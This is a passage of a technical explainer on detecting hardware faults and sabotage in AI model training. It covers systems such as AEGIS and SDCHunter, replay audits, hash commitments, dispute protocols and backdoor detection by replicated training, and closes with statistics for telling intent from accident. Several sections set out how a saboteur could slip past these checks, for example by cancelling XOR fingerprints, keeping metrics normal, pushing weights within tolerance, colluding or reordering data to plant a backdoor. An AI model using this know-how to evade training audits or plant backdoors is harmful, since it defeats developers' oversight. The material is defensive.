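Reproducing a fault at least once with 95% probability takes about 3/p replays, where p is the chance that it recurs in any one replay. A fault that recurs in 1% of replays needs about 300, while the rarest fault in ByteDance's collection, at one in a hundred million, needs about 300 million. Repeating a whole training step that many times is infeasible, but 300 million runs of a 10-microsecond kernel take 50 minutes. Narrowing the fault down to a single kernel first therefore makes confirmation possible.

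SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs in production and reduced the offline search from several days to under an hour. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, compared with 25% for monitoring the loss and gradient norm. The 91% detection rate on injected faults is the better estimate, because the 100% leaves out any defective GPU that passed every test and so was never confirmed.

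### AEGIS: checking while training continues

SDCHunter starts only after something looks wrong, and most corruption gives no such sign. AEGIS, the system that found 18 incidents at ByteDance, checks selected calculations during the run. Lei and colleagues split the work between a sensor and a verifier. The sensor runs a check that takes little compute immediately after a calculation and saves a small amount of evidence if the result looks suspicious. The verifier later determines whether the result is wrong, mostly while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data from another pipeline stage.

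For matrix multiplication, the sensor relies on an old identity:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

Here A and B are matrices and 1 is a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The other route starts with B's row sums, 11 and 15, and multiplies them by A:

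1 · 11 + 2 · 15 = 41

3 · 11 + 4 · 15 = 93

If a faulty GPU computed 51 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 94 instead of 93, which would not match the result from A(B1). The check takes little compute because it never repeats the full multiplication. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while A(B1) takes about 17 million.

Both routes involve rounding. Training usually stores the product in the low-precision bfloat16 format, and the rounding errors in a row of thousands of numbers can add up to more than the error from a real fault. A threshold loose enough to avoid constant false alarms would then miss real faults.

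Lei and colleagues get round this with AEGIS, which uses the fact that the GPU's matrix circuits keep their running totals in single precision and round to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS adds up each row before that final rounding. In one test, they injected errors about as large as the usual discrepancy between the two single-precision calculations, and its checksum caught 98% of them. A checksum computed from the rounded results caught none, and became reliable only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger.

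Rounding can still trigger the sensor occasionally, so AEGIS checks each alarm before confirming an incident. It saves the suspicious row of A and the corresponding row of the result, recomputes the result row, and compares the two versions bit for bit. Under deterministic computation, the same rounding errors occur both times, so rounding alone cannot lead to a confirmed incident. The sensor also raises its threshold after an alarm and lowers it when no more follow, which keeps the verifier from falling behind.

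Attention has its own identity. In the forward pass, attention forms weighted averages, and the weights for each token add up to 1. Let P be the matrix of these weights, dO the gradient that arrives from later layers and dV the gradient that attention passes back to the values it averaged. Then:

dV = PᵀdO

1ᵀdV = (P1)ᵀdO = 1ᵀdO

Each column of dV must therefore have the same sum as the matching column of dO. An earlier error can also break this equality if it causes the weights in P not to add up to 1. The comparison takes little compute and can detect errors in several operations.

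Such identities exist mainly for linear operations. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that suitable ones are difficult or impossible to find for the rest of a network. They also note that Ma and colleagues had little success with checksums on their faulty machines, probably because the faults lay outside the circuits for matrix multiplication.

AEGIS covers more of the network by using calculations that training already performs twice. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. Under deterministic training, the two versions must be identical, so AEGIS fingerprints each and reports a fault if they differ. It needs to check only the last operation in a repeated chain, because an earlier error will normally change the final result too.

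The fingerprint is the XOR of all the numbers in the tensor. Each bit of the fingerprint shows whether an odd or even number of values have a 1 in that position. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel out. For example, the binary numbers 101 and 011 have the XOR 110, and flipping the last bit of both gives 100 and 010, which have the same XOR. Xia and colleagues use a similar fingerprint and add a second one that mixes each value with its position in the tensor, which makes cancellation less likely.

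These fingerprints are suitable for detecting accidental errors. But someone who knew the formula and could choose the altered values could make the changes cancel, leaving the fingerprint unchanged. An investigator of possible sabotage should therefore use a cryptographic hash, which is designed to make it impractical to find different values with the same hash.

Comparing repeated calculations found 12 of the 18 incidents, while the checksums and the warnings based on them found six. In one of the 12, a number saved during the forward pass had changed by one bit by the time the backward pass read it, and the memory's error correction had not detected the change. Because both calculations run on the same GPU, this method would miss an error that the chip made exactly the same way twice.

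AEGIS slowed production training by 0.86% when some of its checks ran only on a random sample of operations. Without sampling, the average slowdown was 1.61% or 2.35%, depending on how many kinds of matrix multiplication it covered. Xia and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.65% to 6.76% for their protection method, which recomputes the queries and keys used in attention and monitors other values for unusual jumps.

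In a separate test on eight machines known to be faulty, AEGIS detected the fault on all eight after ten training runs on each, although none of its individual methods did so alone. Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed in production. The fault affected an operation outside the main layers of the network, where AEGIS had no sensor, and engineers found it while investigating unexpected failures. Lei and colleagues also periodically replayed whole training tasks and found no further discrepancies, but they accept that both checks may have missed rare faults.

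Most of AEGIS's false alarms come from a supplementary warning. AEGIS issues this warning when the checksum discrepancy on one copy of the model is vastly larger than on the others, for example a million times the level that 90% of copies stay below. It issued 21 of these warnings, and at least the three from early in training look false. It issues them without making the exact comparison, so they should count only as leads.

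### Comparing two versions of the software

SDCHunter and AEGIS compare a calculation with another execution of the same code. OpGuard, built by Zhou and colleagues, can also compare different code if both versions are meant to do the same mathematics. It takes fingerprints at points that any implementation of the model must reach, such as the output of an attention block, and finds the first point where two runs differ. The runs can be several code changes apart or use different training frameworks.

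OpGuard has helped diagnose 20 production bugs at ByteDance, including 11 that developers had long been unable to explain. For one of these, the bug that altered a few rows of a model's word table, experienced developers had spent five days repeating experiments and swapping kernels without progress. Replaying the same code would not have exposed some of the other bugs, however many times it was done. For example, two frameworks used different rules for which tokens counted towards the loss, but each would have produced the same result on every replay.

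The same comparison could help find sabotage in code. Many changes to training software are supposed to make it faster or tidier without altering the results. Engineers can run a few training steps before and after such a change and ask whoever wrote it to explain any difference. A harmful edit disguised as routine maintenance would change the results if it affected those steps, but so would an honest edit that rounds differently. Changes meant to alter the mathematics, such as a new learning-rate schedule, change the results even when they are harmless, so the test cannot show whether they are harmful.

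### Replay as evidence about sabotage

An exact replay tests whether the recorded starting checkpoint, code, data, seed and settings produce the original results. Engineers can learn different things from comparing two replays with each other, as SDCHunter does, than from comparing a replay with fingerprints or checkpoints saved during the original run.

| Cause of the damage | Two replays compared with each other | Replay compared with the original run |
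|---|---|---|
| A defective GPU that is still in use | Mismatch if the fault recurs on one side | Mismatch if the fault does not repeat exactly |
| A fault or interference that has since stopped | Match | Mismatch |
| A harmful change to the recorded code, data or settings | Match | Match |
| The same altered library on every machine, in the original run and in the replay | Match | Match |

If engineers have controlled the ordinary sources of nondeterminism, a mismatch between the replay and the original run is strong evidence that some part of the computation departed from the recorded procedure. The cause can be software as well as hardware. For example, AEGIS caught a stray memory write in ByteDance's training framework.

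An exact match between a training run and its replay does not rule out sabotage, because the replay also reproduces the effects of any harmful setting. This is the main weakness of faithful replay, which Xu and colleagues proposed partly for security auditing, and one of their own debugging cases illustrates it. The accuracy of an image classifier suddenly collapsed during training. In ordinary runs with the same seed, this happened after 62,500 steps in one run and not at all in another. With deterministic training it happened reliably at step 54,500, where the gradients became very large, and a lower learning rate fixed it. If somebody had set the learning rate too high on purpose, the replay would have shown the same collapse at the same step. Engineers could have used the replay to help find the harmful setting, but not to learn why it was there.

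Poisoned data, a deliberately wrong formula and a bad mixture of training texts are all part of the recorded procedure, so deterministic training repeats them exactly.

Sabotage can also defeat a comparison between machines. SDCHunter assumes that at least one replica is healthy, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot find the fault if every replica is corrupted in the same way. That assumption is safe for hardware faults, because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently, but it is much less safe against a person who can install the same altered library on the whole cluster. To catch that, engineers need a reference the saboteur cannot alter, such as an independently built copy of the software.

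If the interference stops before the replay, both replicas will be healthy and will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the interference. Engineers can still detect it if they saved trustworthy records of the original run. Replaying from one checkpoint to the next should reproduce the second checkpoint bit for bit. If several healthy machines agree with each other but not with the saved checkpoint, either the original computation went wrong between the two checkpoints or somebody altered the file afterwards.

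That result would not distinguish a saboteur from a defective chip, because a GPU that makes errors very rarely also leaves one corrupted stretch followed by clean replays. ByteDance distrusted one GPU but could not prove it faulty, and replays alone could not have shown whether the chip or a person was responsible.

Engineers also have to choose which steps to replay. Google's system repeats steps with suspicious metrics, so a saboteur who keeps the metrics normal avoids it. Random selection would close part of this gap. Suppose engineers repeated a random 0.25% of steps on separate, trusted machines, the same share that Google replayed for Gemini 2.5. Interference in k steps would then have the following chance of falling into at least one repeated step:

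1 − (1 − 0.0025)ᵏ

The chance of detecting interference is 22% if it affects 100 steps and 92% if it affects 1,000. An attacker who must disturb thousands of steps to do lasting damage would probably be caught, but a single well-placed change would almost certainly go undetected.

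## Having a second party recompute the training

An exact replay convinces only people who trust whoever runs it. A cloud company that trains a model for a customer controls the machines, logs and replay tools, so if it tampered with the run, it could also falsely report that every replay matched. A developer's operations team could deceive its colleagues in the same way, and a developer could deceive outsiders who want to know how it made a model. In these cases, someone else has to repeat all or part of the computation and compare the results.

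### Publishing fingerprints in advance

The comparison is of little use if the trainer can change its account of the run afterwards. To prevent this, the trainer commits to a file by computing its cryptographic hash, typically 32 bytes regardless of file size, and giving the hash to the other party. If the trainer later hands over a different file, the hashes will not match.

Before training starts, the trainer commits to the code, settings, starting weights, seed and data order. It then commits to each checkpoint as the run produces it. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that an attacker can plant a backdoor merely by reordering clean examples, which is why the trainer must commit to the data order. The other party should supply the seed or help to draw it. Otherwise, the trainer could secretly try many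 seeds and commit to the one with the worst result, while still following the committed procedure exactly.

Thousands of separate hashes would be awkward to publish, so the trainer usually combines them in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. With four checkpoints whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and H for the hash function, the tree is:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The trainer publishes only the root. Altering any checkpoint changes its hash, then the hash above it, then the root. To prove that checkpoint 3 belongs to the tree, the trainer reveals the checkpoint, h₄ and h₁₂, and the other party recomputes the root. Each doubling of the number of checkpoints adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a run with 1,024 checkpoints needs only ten hashes.

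In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), hashing the weights and optimizer state took about 2.5 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 15 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one on an Apple M3 chip. *OPEN-1B* hashed the training state at every step, which took about 6 seconds, or 21% of the time per step on the full cluster. The developers expect to save nearly all of that time by hashing on the GPUs instead of copying the data out first.

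Once a trainer has committed to its checkpoints, it can't change them without being detected, but it can commit to doctored checkpoints as easily as to genuine ones. Someone still has to check the computation between them.

### Finding the disputed step

If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets different weights, either the auditor or the original trainer has made an error or cheated. A judge who lacks the resources to train the model then has to decide which party is at fault.

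Both sides start from the same checkpoint 0 and disagree about checkpoint 1,024. They compare hashes at checkpoint 512. If the hashes match, they search the second half of the run; otherwise, they search the first. They keep halving the interval this way, and after ten comparisons they have two neighbouring checkpoints and disagree only about the later one. If the checkpoints are one step apart, the judge recomputes that step from the agreed checkpoint to see whose result is wrong.

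Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, adapted this procedure from work on blockchains. It is called "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash within the time limit fails the audit. The auditor is accountable too, because the judge recomputes the disputed step, which exposes a false accusation.

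Saving a checkpoint at every step would take too much storage for a large model. Arun and colleagues have the trainers save only N checkpoints at first. In a dispute, the trainers rerun the interval in which they diverged, saving N finer checkpoints within it, and continue until they reach a single step. The repeated work, as a share of the original run, is:

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

That is about 5% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up a few hundred gigabytes for N = 20 and a few terabytes for N = 100. The two sides then compare hashes for each operation within the disputed step, so the judge has to recompute only one operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

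The method gives the right answer if at least one trainer is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be honest. If they all cheat in different ways, the judge exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong result. If they all cheat in the same way, no dispute arises. At least two parties also have to do the full training, which doubles the computation before any other overhead. The auditor needs the code, the data and usually the weights, which the developer of a closed model may not want to share.

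Losing a dispute doesn't prove that a trainer cheated. At ByteDance's average rate of one silent hardware error incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a run on 16,000 GPUs for 54 days would have about 11 incidents. An honest trainer would fail an exact audit at each incident it had not caught.

### Rechecking a random sample

An auditor can save most of the cost by repeating only some segments of the run, each from one committed checkpoint to the next. If the auditor rechecks each segment with probability q and the trainer altered m segments, the chance of catching at least one has the same form as for randomly replayed steps:

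1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If the auditor rechecks a random 10% of the segments (q = 0.1), the chance of rechecking at least one altered segment is 10% if the trainer altered one, 65% if it altered ten, and 95% if it altered 29. To raise the chance to 95% when the trainer altered ten, the auditor would have to recheck about 26% of the run.

The auditor has to choose which segments to recompute after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints, because a trainer intent on sabotage who knew the choice in advance would sabotage only the other segments.

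How many segments a saboteur needs to alter depends on the aim. Later honest training often repairs brief damage, as it did on the faulty machines whose loss spiked early in fine-tuning. A saboteur who wants to make the finished model worse probably has to interfere repeatedly or close to the end, so a sensible approach is to recheck the last segments every time and sample the rest. Inserting a backdoor may require altering fewer segments. Jia and colleagues consider a worst case in which the attacker succeeds by altering a single step, although they expect that later training could make the model forget the backdoor.

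### When honest GPUs disagree

Exact comparison works only if two honest parties get identical bits. An organisation can ensure this on its own machines by training deterministically, but an outside auditor often has a different type of GPU, which may add numbers in a different order. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three NVIDIA GPU types with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Each type could repeat its own result exactly, but the three models scored 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%, so an exact comparison between them would have flagged honest training as suspect.

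Chips can also get different results for reasons other than the order of addition. *OPEN-1B* explains that a chip can compute a × b + c with one rounding or with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Averages can differ in the last digit because a CPU divides by the count, while an NVIDIA GPU may multiply by a rounded reciprocal.

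Srivastava and colleagues deal with these differences by training in double precision and rounding each layer's output to single precision, which removes most discrepancies along with the extra digits. Two nearly equal values can still round differently if they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the coarser format held only whole numbers, for example, a trainer with 2.4999 would round to 2, and an auditor with 2.5001 would round to 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

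Copying every rounding decision would create new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2. The trainer rounds down to reach 2, but an auditor who also rounded down would get 1. So the trainer records a rounding direction only for values close to a rounding boundary and tells the auditor to ignore the rest.

With these records, the auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. The tests covered a 23-million-parameter image classifier and GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long when the decisions were recorded, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

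Storage is the bigger obstacle, and it makes the method in this form look impractical for pretraining. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which values would need correcting, so it had to log an entry for every one. For GPT-2, the compressed log took about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a log for the 400 billion tokens used to train OPEN-1B would fill about 16 petabytes, and a larger model would probably need more per token.

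The log also gives the trainer a little freedom. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can find the values where rounding in either direction would pass, train models with different combinations of these choices, and keep the one it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this cannot plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because every candidate comes from the correct data and settings. Their argument is less reassuring about degradation, since a saboteur could keep the worst candidate, although finding it would require training them all. Even if rounding choices produced the full run-to-run variance, the worst of 1,000 models would typically be only about 3.2 standard deviations below average.

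### Accepting results that are close enough

The other way to handle different hardware is to accept a recomputed segment of training if its weights are within some distance of the trainer's. Proof-of-learning, which a team including Jia proposed in 2021, does this. The trainer saves checkpoints, and a verifier repeats some of the segments between them. To save work, the verifier picks the segments in which the weights changed most, assuming that honest training changes them only a little at a time.

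The tolerance has to be at least as large as the usual difference between honest recomputations, so a saboteur can make small changes without being detected. Suppose honest recomputations of a segment differ by up to 1 unit in random directions, and the verifier accepts anything up to 1.5. A trainer could then push the weights half a unit in a chosen direction in every segment and always pass. The verifier wouldn't see the pushes accumulate, because it starts each segment from the trainer's own checkpoint. Over 1,000 segments, the pushes would add up to 500 units because they all point the same way, while random rounding differences of 1 unit would typically add up to only about 32 because they mostly don't. These figures are only illustrative, since training itself would amplify some of these shifts and undo others.

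Other researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this weakness to the errors a verifier must tolerate because of nondeterminism. In 2023, Fang and colleagues, including all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, called the method "more broken than you think". A saboteur could also predict which segments would be chosen, and so had a reason to keep the altered updates small. Arun and colleagues consider such methods suitable at most for low-value tasks.

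A related idea, proof-of-training-data, checks each checkpoint for signs that the model briefly memorised the examples it had just been trained on. This can support a claim that the trainer used the declared data, but it is poor at revealing extra data, because a model can memorise the declared examples and also learn from undeclared ones.

### Replicate Training To Detect

Jia and colleagues use the audit itself to measure how much honest results differ, so they don't need to choose a tolerance in advance. Their method, Replicate Training To Detect, is for a client who has little computing power, can hire several cloud providers, and fears that one of them will insert a backdoor.

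The client divides the run into sub-runs of k steps, gives them all to a main provider, and downloads the weights after each one. For some sub-runs, it also sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers. It then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. The preferred measure, Zest, compares the models' behaviour on a set of examples with parts masked out. Honestly trained models should be close together because they differ only by chance. A backdoored model should be far from the honestly trained ones and from models with other backdoors.

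In the main experiment, 16 providers trained an image classifier. Eight were honest, and the other eight each inserted a different backdoor. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and 28 of them contain two honest models. The client doesn't know which pairs these are, but it assumes that at least half the providers are honest. It sorts the 120 pairwise distances, finds the 28 consecutive values with the smallest spread and treats them as the distances between honest models. An honest main provider should be about equally close to the seven other honest ones. The client therefore uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to look for seven of the main provider's distances that fit this group, and accuses the provider if the test rejects the match at the 1% level.

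Over 15 trials with various datasets and settings, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly. Its one error was flagging an honest provider, so it missed no backdoors. The 16 results in each trial depend on the same set of models, so they are weaker evidence than 240 independent tests would be. Even so, the method compares well with Neural Cleanse, a detector that inspects only the finished model. Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker trained on the backdoored data at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

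This accuracy takes a lot of extra computation. Rechecking s sub-runs of k steps each with n providers adds s · k · (n − 1) steps, and the chance of catching a single altered step in a run of T steps is s · k / T. One of the image-classifier runs had 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps. Rechecking five of them with all 16 providers would add 150,000 steps to a run of 90,000, for an 11% chance of catching one altered step. If exact comparison were possible, one honest auditor could give the same chance with only 10,000 extra steps. The client could hire fewer providers, but the statistical test needs about six honest ones to be reliable.

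The method also assumes that dishonest providers don't collude. If several return the same backdoored model, the distances between the copies are tiny, so they can look like an honest group. Jia and colleagues tested this with three providers that each returned five models, where one provider's five were identical and backdoored. The method still caught that provider because two thirds of the models were honest. The researchers expect many wrong verdicts once colluding models make up half the total. When 15 providers acted independently, the method worked with only 40% of them honest. Separate companies may not be independent if they all use the same software supplier.

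Even without collusion, a high learning rate can defeat the method. When the client raised the rate tenfold, the honest models spread so far apart that the method could no longer pick them out. Zest also works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no equivalent for models that generate text. For their language test, they trained BERT to sort news articles by topic. They tested backdoors but not degradation, and a provider who trained slightly badly on the right data might well produce a model within the spread of the honest ones.

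### Trials on language models

The largest public attempt to let outsiders recompute training exactly is *OPEN-1B*, from Gensyn, a company that wants to pool many untrusted GPUs into a training network. Gensyn trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs, and published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Its software library, RepOps, fixes the order of every sum on all supported hardware. An auditor with one NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor can replay a step by doing the work of the 48 GPUs one after another. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each certify a few steps and together cover the run, but the paper doesn't report how many steps outsiders have checked.

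This made training about five times slower than with standard software, even without the hashing. Arun and colleagues, most of whom also work at Gensyn, had earlier reported a RepOps overhead of about 60% for a similar-sized model on one GPU. The later comparison used a more heavily optimised baseline, which probably explains part of the gap.

Gensyn also trained in 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, and the final loss was about 0.2 higher than in a comparison run in bfloat16. NVIDIA's repeated runs of larger models differed by only about 0.001. A developer who adopted this recipe to guard against subtle degradation would therefore accept a much larger drop in quality than the one it was trying to prevent.

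*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need a second set of machines. A program on the trainer's own computers repeats a random 1% of the training steps and records every step in a signed chain of hashes, in which each entry depends on the one before. Hashing all the weights every time would be slow, so the program hashes a much smaller set of weighted sums of them, chosen so that a change to just a few weights will show up. An outsider can then check the chain without doing any training. The system did best with a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, where training took at most 19% longer in short timing tests.

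The trainer still controls the computer on which this program runs. Liu and Sharma deliberately made the program's code hard to understand, and they assume this prevents the trainer from imitating the program, copying its code or altering it undetected. If that assumption fails, the trainer could sign a false record. Their security proof relies on a stronger cryptographic technique, which they replaced in the practical version to make it faster.

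The system caught almost all data tampering on the scale that other researchers have found can poison a model, but the tests spread the altered data evenly over training. A saboteur could instead put the bad data into a few steps, which would be harder to detect, although it might then have less effect on the finished model. Repeating 1% of steps gives a 95% chance of detecting interference in 300 steps, but about a 10% chance if the interference is in ten steps.

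In principle, cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a second trainer or a hidden program, because anyone can check a proof. But generating them is still far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network of about 10 million parameters. Liu and Sharma cite another system that takes less than a second per step at that size, but large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

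### When both parties run the same flawed recipe

Like a replay, recomputation by a second party repeats any flaw in the declared recipe. Gensyn found a bug of this kind while developing *OPEN-1B*, when the gradient norm in an earlier run began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The engineers traced the rise to their own attention code, which returned zero gradients for the queries in 8-bit arithmetic, and fixed it before the final run. If they had missed the bug, auditors would have run the same code, got the same zeros and certified every step.

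The auditors also depend on RepOps, which Gensyn describes as proprietary, so a flaw in that library could affect both the trainer and the auditors.

A backdoor in the declared training data would also pass the audit. An auditor can establish which documents the model was trained on, and in what order, but this rules out only a backdoor planted with undisclosed data. Gensyn's dataset contains 332 million documents, mostly web pages, and Gensyn relied largely on the quality filters of the people who had compiled them. *OPEN-1B* claims that an audit makes it certain which biases may be present, but this goes too far, because knowing exactly what a model was trained on doesn't establish what it learned.

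Having a second party recompute the training can make sabotage look less likely if both parties use the same compromised models. In Jiemian's account of the ByteDance case, the intern put destructive code into the team's shared models. Another team that loaded those models would probably have had the same problems, and the engineers could have concluded from the matching results that the method itself was at fault.

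## Telling intent from accident

Engineers can use replay and recomputation to find what damaged a run, such as a GPU that returns wrong values or a line of code that zeroes a gradient, but these methods don't show whether anyone intended the damage. Intent affects what the engineers should do next. Replacing a GPU fixes a hardware fault, but if somebody with access to the cluster produced the wrong values, the same person can corrupt the replacement.

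Hospitals and courts face a similar problem when an unusual number of patients die on one person's shifts. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, points out that most murder inquiries start with a known killing and look for the killer, whereas in these cases investigators also have to establish whether anybody killed the patients. Someone investigating a damaged training run likewise has to establish whether anybody sabotaged it and, if so, who.

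### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. Let S stand for sabotage, A for accident and E for the evidence:

P(S | E) / P(A | E) = P(S) / P(A) × P(E | S) / P(E | A)

The left side is the odds of sabotage after seeing the evidence. On the right, P(S)/P(A) is the prior odds, or the odds before seeing the evidence. The other ratio is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under sabotage than under an accident.

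Suppose 1 in 100 confirmed anomalies is deliberate, so the prior odds of sabotage are 1 to 99. If investigators then find evidence that is 20 times more likely under sabotage than under an accident, the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

In a set of 10,000 anomalies, 100 might be deliberate and 9,900 accidental. If a certain kind of incriminating evidence appears in 60% of the deliberate cases and 3% of the accidents, investigators will see it in 60 deliberate cases and 297 accidents. Most of the incriminating evidence comes from accidents because there are so many more of them.

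The probability of sabotage depends as much on the prior as on the evidence:

| Share of anomalies that are deliberate | Evidence 20 times likelier under sabotage | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Accidental faults are common enough to keep the prior probability of sabotage low. At ByteDance's average rate of silent hardware errors, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 45 incidents a year. If somebody sabotaged such a cluster once every two years, there would be about 90 accidental hardware incidents for each act of sabotage, and software bugs would add more accidents.

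Nobody knows the true rate of sabotage. The ByteDance case is one of very few publicly known, and sabotage mistaken for bad luck isn't counted, so a prior based on known cases is probably too low. The prior should also depend on the kind of anomaly, since there are many innocent precedents for wrong arithmetic on one GPU but few for a checkpoint that somebody replaced with a different file.

The prior is far lower in medicine, where Green and colleagues put the odds that any particular practitioner is a serial killer at around one in millions. So even a cluster of deaths that is a million times more likely under murder than under chance may still be a coincidence.

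### Why a tiny p-value is not enough

Investigators often have a p-value instead of a likelihood ratio. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if chance alone were the cause. People regularly mistake it for the probability that chance was the cause, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

At the trial of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, a criminologist put the probability of so many deaths and resuscitations on her shifts at 1 in 342 million. He had multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital where she had worked. This was a mistake, because the product shrinks with every hospital added, even for an innocent nurse. For example, three unremarkable p-values of 0.5 multiply to 0.125. According to Green and colleagues, the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25.

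If a company has 200 innocent engineers, and each has a 1% chance of a striking overlap between their working hours and a series of failures, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will show that overlap. Investigators who found their suspect by looking for the overlap therefore cannot treat it as a 1-in-100 coincidence.

Even after investigators rule out chance, the cause may be a bug or hardware fault rather than sabotage. In a neonatal ward in Toronto, a nurse was suspected over a cluster of deaths, and it emerged only later that new artificial latex in feeding tubes and bottles could have caused them. A statistician looking into deaths on an English neonatal ward worked out the date when the rate rose, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the supplier of milk formula changed. Engineers could likewise date the start of the trouble before they look at who joined the project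 around then.

### Evidence that can separate the two

If a saboteur imitates a common fault perfectly, the damage looks the same whether it was deliberate or accidental. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds of sabotage stay at 1 to 99 however closely engineers examine the damaged tensors. To change the odds, they need evidence about what people, accounts and machines did.

| What to ask | Records needed | Innocent explanation to rule out |
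|---|---|---|
| Does the trouble follow a device? | Serial numbers, and which GPU did which part of each job | An ordinary defect |
| Does it follow a code change? | Version history, and the exact code and libraries each job used | An honest bug |
| Does it follow an account or a person? | Sign-ins, commands and job launches for everyone who does similar work | The person runs the riskiest jobs, or someone else used the account |
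| Does it stop when someone loses access? | The time of every access change, and of everything else that changed | An intermittent fault, or a different change on the same day |
| Does it adapt to the investigation? | Who knew about each check, and when | The check itself disturbed the fault |
| Does it favour someone's interest? | Incidents across all projects, including unaffected ones | The damaged project has a bug of its own |
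| Did someone alter the records? | Copies of logs and checkpoints that staff cannot edit | Routine deletion, a disk failure, or an attempt to hide an honest mistake |

If a problem follows a GPU to another machine, that is strong evidence of a hardware defect and makes sabotage less likely. Someone could have tampered with the GPU, but worn circuits are much more common. If a problem starts with a particular code change, investigators can narrow their search to the people who wrote and approved it. The link to those people is only weak evidence of intent, because people also introduce bugs by accident.

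Evidence against a person is easy to overrate. In 1988 prosecutors in Maryland tried Jane Bolding, an intensive care nurse, for murder. She had been the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. Epidemiologists calculated that her patients were 47.5 times more likely to have a cardiac arrest than other nurses' patients. The judge acquitted her because he found that the state had at most placed her at the scene.

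A person can be at the scene for reasons unrelated to guilt. Green and colleagues think de Berk appeared to have an excess of deaths partly because she was more conscientious than many of her fellow nurses. A nurse who checks patients more often discovers more deaths, and one who arrives early and leaves late is present for more of them. Management also decided to move babies with genetic birth defects to her ward around the time she was promoted to harder tasks.

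An engineer who launches 60% of a company's large jobs will have launched about 60% of those that fail at random. The share will be higher if the company also gives that engineer its least stable experiments. A fair test compares the engineer's failure rate with the rates of other people running similar jobs on similar machines. Even when a failure is clearly linked to an account, someone else may have been using it, so investigators need sign-in records that show the device and location as well as the name.

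Trouble that stops when a suspect loses access seems more persuasive, but its weight depends on how long the quiet lasts. Suppose innocent incidents occur at random, on average every eight days. The chance of none in the next t days is:

P(no incident in t days) = e^(−t/8)

Two quiet weeks would then happen by chance 17% of the time. Even if sabotage had caused all the trouble, so that quiet was certain after the suspect lost access, the likelihood ratio would be only about 6. A ratio of 20 would take 24 quiet days. These figures assume that nothing else changed, but an alarmed team restarts jobs, swaps machines and checks its code more carefully in the same week, and any of those could end an ordinary fault. The CDC, the US public health agency, concluded that the "epidemic" of cardiac arrests had ceased when Bolding left her unit, but its conclusion did not persuade the judge either.

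Sabotage can also continue after the saboteur loses access, because the code stays in place. In an extreme case, code written by Davis Lu, a software developer in the United States, locked out thousands of his employer's users when the company disabled his account, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* (2025). Problems that persist after a suspect leaves may therefore still be that person's sabotage.

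A saboteur may stop after learning of an investigation, but monitoring can also change how faulty hardware behaves. Heavy monitoring alone made errors rarer on two of ByteDance's faulty GPUs. To separate these effects, engineers can run the same monitoring twice and tell the team about it only once. An effect of the monitoring itself should appear both times. If the trouble repeatedly disappears only when people know about the monitoring, sabotage becomes considerably more likely. The test requires a record of who had read the monitoring plans.

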